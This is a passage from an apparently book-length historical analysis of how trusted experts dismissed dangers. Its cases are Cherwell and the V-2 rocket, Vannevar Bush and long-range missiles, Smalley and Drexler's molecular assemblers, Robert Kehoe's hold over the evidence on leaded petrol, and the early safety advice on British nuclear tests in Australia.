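At a meeting on 25 October, Cherwell still expected the rocket to prove "a mare's nest", and his objections were still to a rocket weighing about sixty tons. The Defence Committee approved more bombing anyway. By early autumn officials had also planned to move 120,000 people out of London and the Portsmouth and Southampton area, and were stockpiling shelters.

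So Cherwell's dismissal never became Britain's position. Although he was close to Churchill, the government acted against his advice in both June and October. He fails the influence test on this subject, probably in part because Churchill could hear from another physicist who had his own evidence.

The people who took the rocket seriously made large mistakes too. In his report of 26 August (*Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development*), Sandys (1943) thought a range of 200 miles possible if the Germans had a new fuel "with a very high calorific value", and he expected railway lines and turntables at the firing sites. The V-2 ran on alcohol, and troops could launch it from a simple platform of concrete or wooden sleepers. In November the scientists still described a rocket of sixty to seventy tons with a ten-ton warhead. They thought it would need a mortar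 or a second stage to get it started, and intelligence officers wasted a lot of effort looking for mortars.

Cherwell had been right to suspect a flying bomb, though. The Germans had fired one from a ramp at Peenemünde on 24 December 1942, and were developing the rocket at the same station. At the June meeting, the Defence Committee had asked Sandys to look into pilotless aircraft with Jones's help, partly out of concern that the rocket might distract everyone from other projects. Cherwell's scepticism may have contributed to this decision, although an agent's report of a winged weapon also influenced it. Jones had details of the flying bomb's performance before the end of 1943, which gave engineers time to design defences against it.

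The first V-2s hit Britain in September 1944, one day after the government announced at a press conference that the "Battle of London" was over. Ministers then kept the rockets secret for two months, and Londoners joked that another gas main had exploded (Hall 2021, *'Flying Gas Mains'*). Over seven months, 1,115 rockets fell on Britain and killed 2,855 people, or between two and three per rocket. The theoretical forecast of 108,000 deaths had assumed a warhead ten times too heavy and implied 150 deaths per rocket, nearly sixty times the actual rate.

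### Bush and the 3,000-mile rocket

Cherwell had also argued that the Germans would not put so much effort into such a clumsy weapon. Vannevar Bush, the American engineer who had run the United States' wartime scientific research, wrote in 1949 that the V-2 had cost the Germans far more than it was worth. He thought they could have used the same skills and materials to much greater advantage on jet fighters. If Bush was right, Cherwell's mistake was to expect Hitler to use Germany's resources sensibly.

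By then Bush was well known as a critic of long-range missiles. *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (Gainor, 2011) records his statements on the subject. In August 1945 Bush told military planners that he doubted a rocket like the V-2 could ever fly more than 1,000 miles. That December he told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible today and will be impossible for many years". In 1948, as head of the board that coordinated military research, he advised the secretary of defense that long-range strategic missiles would be a waste.

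In his 1949 book, *Modern Arms and Free Men*, Bush raised three objections to long-range missiles. He thought the V-2 was already near the limit for a single-stage rocket with chemical fuel, he doubted that long-range missiles could hit distant targets, and he called their cost "astronomical". He argued that nobody would trust an atomic bomb to an erratic rocket as long as the bombs were scarce and expensive.

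The rocket equation shows what Bush was worried about. A warhead has to reach roughly 15,000 miles an hour to travel 5,000 miles. With the V-2's exhaust speed, and ignoring all losses, fuel would have to make up about 97% of the rocket's launch weight, compared with 69% in the V-2. The remaining 3% would be too little for the engine, tanks and a heavy atomic bomb. But better fuels raise the exhaust speed, and a rocket with several stages can drop its empty tanks as it climbs. Bush mentioned stages, which he thought would cost too much, but Gainor points out that Bush left out better fuels.

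### The missile that the Air Force cancelled

While Bush was making these arguments, engineers at the aircraft company Convair were studying long-range missiles for the Army Air Forces, which had hired the company in 1946 for a project called MX-774. Karel Bossart's team concentrated on reducing dead weight. They used the rocket's outer skin as the wall of its fuel tanks and kept it stiff with internal pressure, which saved the weight of separate tanks and braces. They also designed the warhead to separate after the engine stopped, so that only the warhead would need protection from the heat of re-entry.

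The Air Forces cancelled MX-774 in July 1947. Officials had already cut that year's missile budget from $29 million to $13 million, and the general in charge of the cuts did not expect useful results from a 5,000-mile rocket for eight to ten years. His staff also objected that they calculated a range of only 1,500 miles on alcohol, even for the two-stage version, and knew very little about materials that could protect a warhead from the heat. Convair used the leftover money to launch three test rockets in 1948. Two exploded within a minute and the third reached only ten miles of a planned hundred, though the company believed it had learned the cause of every failure.

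Guyford Stever, an engineer who advised the Air Force at the time, gives much the same account of the decision in *In War and Peace* (2002). He writes that the service ended its ballistic missile programme essentially for budget reasons. It expected long-range missiles to matter eventually but thought they would take at least ten years. Stever considers that a fairly good estimate, because the first American intercontinental missile, the Atlas, entered service in September 1959. That was nearly fourteen years after Bush said such a missile was "many years" away.

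Stever adds that inaccuracy was a serious objection. The V-2 typically missed by about four miles after flying a few hundred, so a 3,000-mile missile with the same rate of error would miss by about sixty.

### Von Neumann's lighter bomb

The mathematician John von Neumann helped change the answer. In March 1953 he and the physicist Edward Teller told the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board that they expected a new kind of hydrogen bomb could, by 1960, weigh less than a ton and explode with the force of a million tons of TNT. That was fifty times the power of the warhead planners had first intended for the Atlas missile, which the Air Force had been developing slowly since 1951.

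Bernard Schriever, an Air Force colonel at the meeting, visited von Neumann in Princeton to make sure he had understood. Trevor Gardner, who was responsible for Air Force research, made the same trip soon afterwards. That autumn Gardner set up a committee of eleven scientists and engineers, later known as the Tea Pot Committee, with von Neumann as chairman. In February 1954 it recommended radically reorganising the Atlas programme to produce a working missile within six to eight years. On 19 March the secretary of the Air Force ordered the service to proceed.

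A lighter warhead meant a much smaller rocket. Schriever later estimated that a missile designed in 1951 would have weighed a million pounds, four times as much as the Atlas. Re-entry also became an easier problem in 1952, when the engineer Harvey Allen worked out that a blunt warhead would survive it better than a pointed one, because it would push much of the heat into the surrounding air.

The more powerful bomb also made accuracy less important, but perhaps not enough to explain how far the committee relaxed the requirement. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the bomb's power, so a bomb fifty times as powerful reaches slightly less than four times as far. The committee raised the permitted miss from 1,500 feet to two or three nautical miles, eight to twelve times as far. The old requirement was therefore probably stricter than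 it needed to be. Gainor reports the historian Donald MacKenzie's suggestion that the Air Force's preference for bombers may have influenced the old requirement.

Gardner already wanted the missile, and he later recalled choosing committee members who might win over sceptical officers. This resembles Boswell's substantiating use of experts. But von Neumann's prediction did more than support a decision Gardner had already made. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, reached similar technical conclusions in a study it had largely finished by November 1953. On 1 March 1954, before the Air Force gave its order, a test in the Pacific showed that the lighter type of bomb worked.

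Von Neumann's views on the Soviet Union were less well founded, because he had helped develop hydrogen bombs but had no comparable knowledge of what the Soviet government was building. The other committee members insisted on softening the warnings about Soviet missiles in the first draft of their report because the intelligence was sparse. Von Neumann added a personal statement expressing "grave concern" that the Soviets might be ahead. According to Gainor, the Soviets did not formally approve their own intercontinental missile until 1954.

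### Did Bush cause the delay?

Gainor argues that missiles had low priority before 1954 mainly because early atomic bombs had limited power and the missiles were difficult to build. He does not think the evidence supports a story in which one famous scientist held back the technology until another rescued it. He also disputes an older explanation by the political scientist Edmund Beard, who blamed Air Force officers for being too attached to piloted aircraft.

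The influence test mostly supports Gainor's view. President Truman was cutting military spending regardless of what Bush thought of missiles, and the Air Force was building bombers that could carry the bombs it already had. Other influential people shared Bush's doubts. In 1947, military scientists told a Convair representative that missiles with a range of more than 3,000 miles were at least 25 years away. But some people were more optimistic than Bush, including Henry Arnold, the commander of the Air Forces.

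Bush left government in 1948, but the Air Force did not resume work on the missile until 1951, when the Korean War had raised military budgets, and did not treat it as urgent until the hydrogen bomb strengthened the case for it. This delay is the best evidence that he was not the main obstacle, since work should otherwise have picked up soon after he left.

Bush probably still had some effect. Gainor thinks Bush's influence on official attitudes "cannot be discounted", and that with so little money available, Bush may have needed only to state his objections. The influence test can easily miss an effect like this.

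It is also unclear how much the American programme was delayed. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite on one of its missiles in 1957, many Americans assumed that their country had started years too late. Gainor's more recent sources show that both countries began their intercontinental missile programmes in earnest in 1954 and first flew the missiles in 1957. The United States was therefore not far behind, though it might have been able to move faster.

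An earlier start might have helped, even without the hydrogen bomb. Gainor quotes the historian Kenneth Werrell, who described a trap in which missile developers needed money to show that their missiles worked but could not get it until they had shown this. Gainor thinks there is some truth in this. The original MX-774 contract was for only $1.4 million, and Convair later used many of its weight-saving ideas in the Atlas. Bush had a good case in 1947 against buying a fleet of intercontinental missiles, but a much weaker one against continuing to pay Bossart's team.

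## Richard Smalley and the self-replicating machines that Washington set aside

In the 1980s the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed the assembler, a machine about the size of a protein that would build things a few atoms at a time by bringing reactive molecules together in exactly the right place. In his 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*, he predicted that assemblers would make almost anything without pollution and help people colonise the solar system. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that assemblers were physically impossible. Nobody has built one, but that does not mean his argument was right.

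A single assembler adding a million carbon atoms a second to a diamond would need about 1.6 billion years to make a gram. Making anything useful would therefore take an enormous number of assemblers, and the obvious way to get them was to have assemblers build more assemblers.

The same idea makes them frightening. Suppose an escaped assembler weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and can copy itself every hour from whatever it finds. After a hundred hours the copies would weigh about a trillion tonnes, roughly the dry weight of everything alive on Earth. In this scenario, known as "grey goo", real machines would probably run short of energy or some scarce element long before then, but they might do a lot of damage first. Drexler himself warned that replicating assemblers "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth".

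The fear spread in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote about it in *Wired* and urged a moratorium on further research. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* had a similar theme. Some campaigners had wider worries. According to eWeek's *Growing Smaller*, a group in Winnipeg called for an immediate halt to the commercial production of all nanomaterials, which are materials with structures a few billionths of a metre across.

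### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley shared the 1996 chemistry prize for discovering buckyballs, which are hollow cages of sixty carbon atoms. He was also a leading advocate of federal spending on nanotechnology. He had read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later told Drexler that it had started his own interest in the field. But in lectures, and in a Scientific American article in September 2001, he argued that assemblers could not work. His argument went roughly like this:

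1. To build something one atom at a time, a machine must control the atom it is adding and the other atoms taking part in the reaction.
2. It needs a "finger" to hold each of them.
3. Fingers are made of atoms too, so they are too fat to fit into such a small space together.
4. A finger that grips an atom has to stick to it, and may not be able to let go.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters in which the two men argued about this. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He wanted to position whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together. Similarly, someone hanging up a coat can hold it by the collar without needing a hand for each sleeve. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins, both do precise chemistry without fingers.

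Smalley answered that a molecule contains several atoms, so controlling it would take even more fingers than controlling a single atom. This missed Drexler's point. The second step of Smalley's argument was wrong, and without it the third does not matter. The fourth step still matters, because a machine that holds a molecule by one end must eventually let go.

### Enzymes and water

Smalley then argued that if assemblers were like enzymes, they would need water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. If they did not use water, he wrote, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

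Smalley overstated the need for water. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of American nanotechnology research, gives as an exception the cluster of proteins that produces oxygen in photosynthesis, which is found in every green plant and does not operate in a watery environment.

Drexler replied that his machines would contain no enzymes. By 2003 he was describing a factory that would fit on a desk, with tiny conveyors carrying molecules to devices that pressed them together. This is *mechanosynthesis*, or chemistry done by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules. Keeping molecules apart until they were in position would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a step still gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or choose something else to make.

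Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. He wrote that you cannot make molecules react the way you want by pushing them together, any more than you can make a boy and a girl fall in love that way. The molecules will react, but usually in the wrong way. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

This was a reasonable thing for a chemist to say, and experiments could test it. But Smalley went much further when he took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed with him, and promised that there would never be a self-replicating mechanical nanobot. At the end of the letter, he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He described visiting schools near Houston where pupils had written essays about nanotechnology, and nearly half of the essays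 he read assumed that such nanobots were possible.

Smalley was much closer to his own field than Linus Pauling was when Pauling recommended vitamin C for colds. But Drexler was right that the question also involved systems engineering, such as how a factory copes with broken parts. Smalley had good reasons to reject the designs he had in mind, but he assumed those reasons also ruled out everyone else's designs. Drexler's case was weak too in that he had published calculations but had no experiments showing that his factories would work.

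Smalley also had something to lose because, according to Baum, he believed that talk of dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. He may have been sincere about the chemistry, but it was convenient for him to conclude that self-replicating machines, the most frightening prospect in his field, were impossible.

### What the government paid for

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. McCray (2005), in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, traces its origins mainly to Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation. Roco spent years organising workshops and persuading government agencies, and he wanted to rid the subject of exaggerated claims. In March 1999 he presented a plan costing about $500 million to two White House officials, who chose it over competing proposals.

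That June, Smalley testified to a House committee that nanotechnology had a "tremendously promising new future" and that the money would go to many small laboratories. McCray thinks Smalley and the other witnesses had little persuading to do.

Congress approved $465 million for nanotechnology research in late 2000, 72% more than the government had spent the year before. The priorities included new materials, electronics and biological sensors. The nanotechnology initiative coordinated research across agencies but did not award grants itself, so no single official had to decide whether to reject Drexler.

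Supporters of the initiative still borrowed some of Drexler's ideas to promote it. In 1998 Clinton's science adviser, Neal Lane, told Congress about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea that McCray says came "straight from Drexler's writings".

### One word in the 2003 act

The U.S. *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* became law on 3 December 2003, two days after the letters appeared in print. It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years and ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for manufacturing.

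Self-assembly differs from the process Drexler proposed, despite the similar name. Water molecules assemble themselves into ice when a bucket freezes, without a machine to put them in place. *Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), on the website Nanotechnology Now, complained that Congress had left out molecular manufacturing, Drexler's name for building things with machines that position molecules.

But in the same section of the act, Congress asked for a study of whether the country needed standards for self-replicating nanoscale machines and for releasing them into the environment. This suggests that Smalley had not convinced everyone that grey goo was impossible.

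The National Research Council carried out both studies. Its committee quickly concluded that self-assembly was feasible, because manufacturers already used it to make materials and simple devices. It also explained that self-assembly alone would not be enough for complicated products, because every added part is another chance for an error and simple self-assembly cannot correct errors.

The committee also considered Drexler's kind of manufacturing. It found that the technical arguments used accepted science but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. It said the speeds and error rates that such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to then-current studies of space elevators. Rockets have since reached space but nobody has built a space elevator, so the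 comparison does little to settle whether Drexler's manufacturing would work. The committee recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory to physical results.

This was close to what Drexler had wanted when he asked Smalley in 2003 to support an independent review. But the council's chapter on responsible development is mostly about whether nanoparticles are toxic, and its main text does not discuss self-replicating machines.

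Around the end of 2009, Adam Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis that no federal research funding had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, not even to the basic experiments the council had recommended.

### Was Smalley the reason?

Smalley was probably not the main reason Washington set aside self-replicating machines. McCray describes scientists working hard in the 1990s to separate their research from Drexler's, because they wanted federal money and did not want politicians to confuse the two. One critic had called Drexler's ideas "nanoreligion" in 1991, ten years before Smalley's article. Critics also worried that Drexler was drawing attention, and possibly funding, away from laboratory work. Chemists and materials scientists therefore had their own reasons to leave him out, and many of them reviewed grants or advised agencies.

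The timing is also evidence against Smalley's influence. Congress had been funding the initiative for about a year when Scientific American published his objections. Long before that, in June 1992, Drexler had testified to a Senate subcommittee whose chairman, Al Gore, was enthusiastic about his ideas. Gore became vice-president seven months later, but the administration still did not set up a programme to build assemblers.

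Smalley died in October 2005, and the National Research Council recommended experiments the next year. The government still did not start funding mechanosynthesis soon afterwards, which may suggest that he was not the main obstacle. But this part of the influence test is not decisive, because his argument could have continued to influence policy after his death.

Smalley may have mattered more to how officials talked about the danger. After Joy's article, anyone promoting nanotechnology needed an answer about grey goo, and Smalley, a Nobel laureate, had supplied a very reassuring one. This would be an example of Boswell's substantiating use of experts. Drexler complained that the initiative's leaders had neglected his kind of nanotechnology because they feared that public concern would interfere with funding. He was not neutral, but McCray's account of the competition for money makes the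 charge plausible.

The physicist Richard Jones, commenting on Keiper's article, called it misleading to say that chemists had hijacked a programme meant for Drexler. He also made a better criticism of Drexler than Smalley's argument about fingers, without having to claim that tiny factories were impossible. Physics works differently in water at the scale of molecules, and biological machines depend on those differences, so they are poor evidence that engineers could shrink an ordinary factory to the same size.

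### Britain asks a panel

In Britain, a panel set up by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported on nanotechnology in 2004. According to the National Research Council, the report called for more research on the technology's risks and for a government programme on toxic effects. The British government agreed that more research was needed but did not at first say how it would be done. In December 2005 it published a list of gaps in what scientists knew about nanoparticles.

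So a panel in one country and a committee in another reached much the same practical priority, which makes it less likely that American policy depended on Smalley's personal opinion. But the two groups were not fully independent, because British scientists could also read Scientific American. Using a panel also does not remove competing interests if its members come from the fields that want the money.

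### Drexler gives up on grey goo

In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, in June 2004, Drexler called the grey goo scenario an "obsolete distraction". He and Chris Phoenix had just published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. They argued that a desktop factory would be simpler and more efficient, and that, like a printer, it would be unable to move around on its own. Nobody would have a good reason to take on the difficult engineering of a runaway replicator. That October the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, issued guidelines that also treated self-replication as unnecessary.

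This was only a partial retreat. Drexler still wrote that physical law did not forbid runaway replication. He had also told Smalley that a desktop factory could make more desktop factories, so he still expected machines to multiply, but only when people supplied materials and instructions. He now thought the main danger was what people might deliberately do with such powerful technology, including making weapons.

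Smalley could have reassured the children of Houston in much the same way, by telling them that nobody knew how to build a nanobot and that a sensible engineer would not want to. This would have been less comforting than calling nanobots impossible, but easier to defend. Somebody who wanted to cause a disaster would not care that a printer was more efficient, so the argument still relies on a guess about people, like Cherwell's guess that the Germans would not waste their money on a rocket.

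### What chemists could build by 2026

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, now does some of the chemistry that Smalley doubted. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen spots on a silicon chip. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image single atoms. The microscope normally has a sharp tip above a flat sample, but they lowered a flat chip towards upright molecules on the sample.

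Each molecule is a small cage on three legs, with a pair of carbon atoms on top and an iodine atom as a cap. To transfer the carbon, the researchers:

1. knock two hydrogen atoms off the chip, which leaves two silicon atoms ready to form bonds;
2. remove the iodine from the molecule, so that the carbon is ready to bond as well;
3. line up the two, switch off the voltage and lower the chip in tiny steps until the carbon bonds to it;
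4. pull the chip away, which usually breaks the bond between the carbon and the cage.

No fingers hold the individual atoms, and there is no water. Everything happens in a vacuum, four degrees above absolute zero. The team put nine pairs, or 18 atoms, in an X shape. They also added new pairs to existing ones to make four-atom chains, a structure that nobody had reported before. They built one pattern of two chains side by side in four steps, and tried each step many times:

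| Step | Successful attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place the first pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying these rates gives about a 70% chance of completing all four steps without a mistake. That is impressive for a pattern of eight atoms, but far too low for a factory. Even if each step succeeded 97% of the time, a machine that couldn't find and fix its errors would complete a hundred steps without a mistake only about one time in twenty.

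The company ran into a real version of the sticky-fingers problem in another experiment. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes using the same molecule on bare silicon, without the protective hydrogen. The molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. Smalley had predicted this kind of trouble when he wrote that pushing molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction.

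But chemists could direct the carbon to the target spot by covering the chip with hydrogen and clearing only that spot. To remove silicon, Blue and colleagues designed a molecule that held its carbon more tightly, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon. The new molecule pulled out silicon in all 163 attempts. In 2003, Drexler had recommended this kind of change to the reactants or the conditions.

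None of this is close to an assembler. The microscope is far bigger than anything it builds, chemists make the molecules by ordinary methods, and each carbon transfer uses up a fresh molecule. Drexler expected about a million operations a second, while these researchers lowered the chip in steps shorter than a carbon pair and stopped at each step to take an image. Automation may speed up this sort of work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that can manipulate single molecules.

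Nobody has yet built a self-replicating nanobot, as Smalley predicted, but his argument that it was impossible was unsound. The experiments show that precise mechanical chemistry can work on a dry surface without fingers. They do not show that it can make a wide range of products, and few reactions work reliably yet. Drexler also greatly overstated the urgency in 2003, when he warned that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to "unilateral disarmament"; more than twenty years later, no country has the weapon he feared.

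The lack of assemblers would be stronger evidence for Smalley if many people had tried to make them. Like the early developers of long-range missiles, Drexler's supporters needed money to produce the results that would attract funding. The Ottawa team includes Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, who have promoted mechanosynthesis for years. A banknote company and Canada's government each paid for part of its work.

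## When the trusted expert also controls the evidence: leaded petrol and nuclear tests

Cherwell lost the argument over the German rocket partly because R. V. Jones had photographs, agents' reports and a circular about petrol coupons, none of which depended on Cherwell. If Cherwell had run the only reconnaissance squadron and decided where it flew, it would have been very hard to prove him wrong before a rocket landed.

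An *evidence monopoly* exists when the expert who judges a danger also controls most of the data about it. It makes a dismissal of the danger last, because critics are told, correctly, that they have no data, and the one person who could collect it sees no need to. This can happen even if the expert is honest. If the expert's laboratory measures something wrongly, the same mistake will appear in every study, and the studies will seem to confirm one another.

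### The 1925 conference

In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and workers who made the additive soon began to hallucinate and die. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, counts 13 to 15 known deaths and more than 300 men who became psychotic. The makers suspended sales in May 1925, and the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference in Washington for 20 May.

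Everyone at the conference agreed that the factory deaths had to stop, but they disagreed about exhaust fumes. In the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that cars would scatter about 50,000 tons of lead over the country every year if all American petrol contained the additive. Aub did not know whether this would poison anybody, but he thought somebody should first prove that it would not. Yandell Henderson of Yale estimated that a person who spent ten hours a day in heavy traffic would inhale half a milligram of lead. One authority thought twice that amount would almost certainly cause poisoning.

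Robert Kehoe, a 31-year-old doctor who had been investigating the factories for General Motors, wanted critics of leaded petrol to bear the burden of proof. He promised that the company would stop selling it "from that moment" if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, but said nobody should give up such a useful product "on the basis of opinions". Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, describes how this became the American rule for lead over the next four decades, under which the public would go on breathing it until somebody proved harm.

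Kehoe's demand was reasonable enough in 1925, because his critics were guessing. Henderson's estimate implies roughly 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. City air in the 1960s contained about one microgram per cubic metre, although Henderson was describing a street packed with cars. Kehoe's demand would have been much easier to defend if someone independent had then collected the facts.

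The conference asked for a committee of experts, paid for entirely with public money. The committee's findings appeared the following January in *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities Appointed by the Surgeon General* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926). The committee saw "no good grounds" for banning leaded petrol as long as regulations controlled its sale and use. It also warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease in susceptible people, and said that the investigation must not lapse. But the Public Health Service refused to pay for more research and took Kehoe's advice that the work should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned".

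The government helped create Kehoe's monopoly on the evidence, apparently to save money. The lead industry built him a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of his research and paid his salary, except for one dollar a year from the university. He was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive. He told the university's president that his laboratory was "the only source of new information on this subject". Leaded petrol went back on sale in June 1926, and by the early 1970s American cars were releasing more than 270,000 tons of lead a year.

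### Lead in people who never worked with it

To find out whether a job exposes people to lead, a researcher has to compare the workers with people who have not been exposed. Kehoe had trouble with this from the start. He told the conference that even the untreated animals in his experiments had absorbed lead. Garages had been sending back cans of concentrated additive faster than the company could dispose of them, and the surplus cans had ended up in the room with the animals.

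The people Kehoe used for comparison had also been exposed to lead. At a factory in Dayton, Ohio, he found lead in the blood of workers who did not handle the petrol additive, and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. Critics pointed out that these men still worked in a lead plant. Kehoe then tested people in a village outside Mexico City, found lead in them too, and said that this settled the matter. But the villagers used lead-glazed pottery for their food, which Kehoe knew but thought made little difference.

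At the conference, Aub had insisted that normal people had no lead in their urine or stools. Kehoe was closer to the truth, since better measurements later found lead in ordinary Americans. But Kehoe wrongly assumed that a common amount was natural and that a natural amount was safe. This was a bit like testing whether cigarettes cause coughing by comparing people who smoke two packs a day with people who smoke one.

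Kehoe also measured how much lead volunteers took in and excreted, and found that the two amounts usually came into balance. He took this as a sign that the body could cope. But a balance shows only that the amount of lead in the body has stopped rising, and that amount may be high.

Kehoe's standard for harm made the problem worse. He told senators in 1966 that lead poisoning did not occur in young children with less than 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. He defined poisoning as an illness that a doctor could diagnose, which would have excluded a child who had only become a little slower at school. He had made his name protecting factory workers from large doses, but government officials also accepted his word about small doses in everyone else.

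### A geochemist's contaminated samples

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), found the problem while using lead in minerals to date the Earth. His samples contained far too much lead. He traced the excess to his chemicals, his water and the air in the room, and built an extremely clean laboratory to keep it out. Kehoe's chemicals and instruments were also contaminated, which blurred the difference between people exposed to lead and people who supposedly were not.

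Patterson could now ask how much lead was in the environment before people started mining it. Caltech's *Lead*, an October 1965 summary of his work, gives several reasons to think there was much less. Industry was producing about 100 times as much lead as rivers naturally carried into the oceans in dissolved form. The proportions of lead's isotopes also vary by source. Lead from Los Angeles air, San Diego petrol and snow on a remote Californian mountain had matching proportions, but lead that settled on the nearby ocean floor in prehistoric times had different ones. Samples from the Greenland ice sheet suggested that lead in snow had risen substantially over several decades, although Patterson and his colleagues were still analysing ice from a more remote site.

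He then estimated how much lead people's bodies absorbed:

| Source | Natural (micrograms a day) | American city in 1965 (micrograms a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| Air | 0.004 | 10 |
| Total | about 1 | 31 |

Smoking a pack and a half a day added another 10 micrograms of lead, because farmers sprayed tobacco with lead arsenate. Patterson thought the average American's body contained about 100 times the natural amount.

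Nobody had measured the natural figures directly, so Patterson inferred them by comparing lead with other metals, such as barium and tin. This was the weakest part of his argument. Kehoe reviewed the article for a medical journal and recommended publishing it so that everyone could see its faults. He wrote that Patterson had stepped into a field "of which he is so woefully ignorant", accusing him of what Ballantyne would later call epistemic trespassing.

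Patterson's evidence refuted the claim that the usual amount of lead was natural, but it did not show that this amount made people ill. He suspected it did, and other researchers had to find out whether he was right. Needleman, who admired Patterson, writes that almost all the later research supported his predictions.

Kehoe's monopoly on the evidence failed because Patterson needed nothing from his laboratory. Patterson had samples of snow, seawater and rock, and research money from the Public Health Service and the Atomic Energy Commission. By his own account, people from the Ethyl Corporation then visited him and offered to fund research that would help their cause. His long-standing contract with the Public Health Service ended soon afterwards, as did a large one with the American Petroleum Institute.

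### Taking the lead out

Kehoe and Patterson both testified to a Senate subcommittee in June 1966. Kehoe said that he had more experience in the field than anyone else alive, which may well have been true. He also said that the lead in Cincinnati's air had decreased. According to Needleman, Kehoe's team had taken a larger share of its early samples than of its later ones at industrial sites, which may have been enough to explain the decrease. Patterson pointed out that a national monitoring network, the senators' only source of measurements besides Kehoe, had found an increase in the same city.

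Kehoe's influence lasted a few years longer. In 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency paid the National Research Council to review the dangers of lead in the air. The council made Kehoe a consultant, asked an employee of the chemical company DuPont to draft two important sections, and left Patterson out. Needleman calls the report a failure. A panel is not much of a safeguard if its members learned the subject from the person whose work they are checking. The council's second committee, which reported in 1980, included Patterson, who wrote a chapter disagreeing with his colleagues.

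The Environmental Protection Agency began cutting the lead in petrol in the 1970s, and a ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996. The average level of lead in American children's blood fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 in the late 1990s. The removal of lead from petrol was probably the main reason, though food companies also stopped sealing cans with lead solder. Even the 1978 average was less than a fifth of Kehoe's threshold for poisoning, yet researchers kept finding that lower and lower levels affected children's performance in psychological tests.

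Leaded petrol would almost certainly have survived 1926 without Kehoe. Cumming had no legal power to ban it, and he opened the conference by saying that the assurances he had received made him sure no ban would be needed. The seven experts saw no grounds for a ban either, including David Edsall of Harvard, who had spoken about the dangers at the conference. The companies had a great deal of money at stake and could have found another scientist. *Ethyl lead gas history* says they financed scientists willing to support them.

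Kehoe probably made more difference later. His safety measures had made the factories less dangerous, and he went on to lead several professional societies, so officials had good reason to respect him. A less capable company doctor might have lost the argument sooner.

The last part of the influence test is hard to apply, because Kehoe never changed his mind and still had access when policy began to shift. The difference was that other people now had evidence, which suggests that his control of the data had mattered more than his personal standing. But carmakers also began fitting catalytic converters in the mid-1970s, and lead ruins them, so the industry needed unleaded petrol regardless of what anyone thought about lead in blood.

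### Safety advice for the British bomb

In September 1950 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked his Australian counterpart, Robert Menzies, whether Britain could test its first atomic bomb in Australia. Menzies agreed in principle three days later. The Royal Commission into British Nuclear Tests in Australia (1985) found that he did so without consulting his cabinet or having any scientific knowledge of the hazards. In January 1952 he told the British that he would need a "categorical and authoritative statement" that the effects would be innocuous, and he received one within five days. Menzies was asking for backing rather than advice, which Boswell calls the substantiating use of expertise.

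Ernest Titterton was a British physicist who had worked on the American atomic bomb. He stayed until 1947, longer than any of his British colleagues, and became a professor in Canberra in 1950, according to Pearls and Irritations' *The Ticking Time Bombs of Nuclear Australia*. He and the defence scientist Leslie Martin assured the Australian government that two tests planned for 1953 would be safe. The explosions were about twice as powerful as those described in the planning document.

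Australia set up a safety committee in 1955, with Martin as its first chairman and Titterton as a member. Menzies wanted members who had no interest in the success of the tests, but Titterton had helped with the earlier ones. Britain also vetted the members. Mark Oliphant, one of Australia's foremost nuclear physicists, was not included, possibly because the Americans considered him a security risk.

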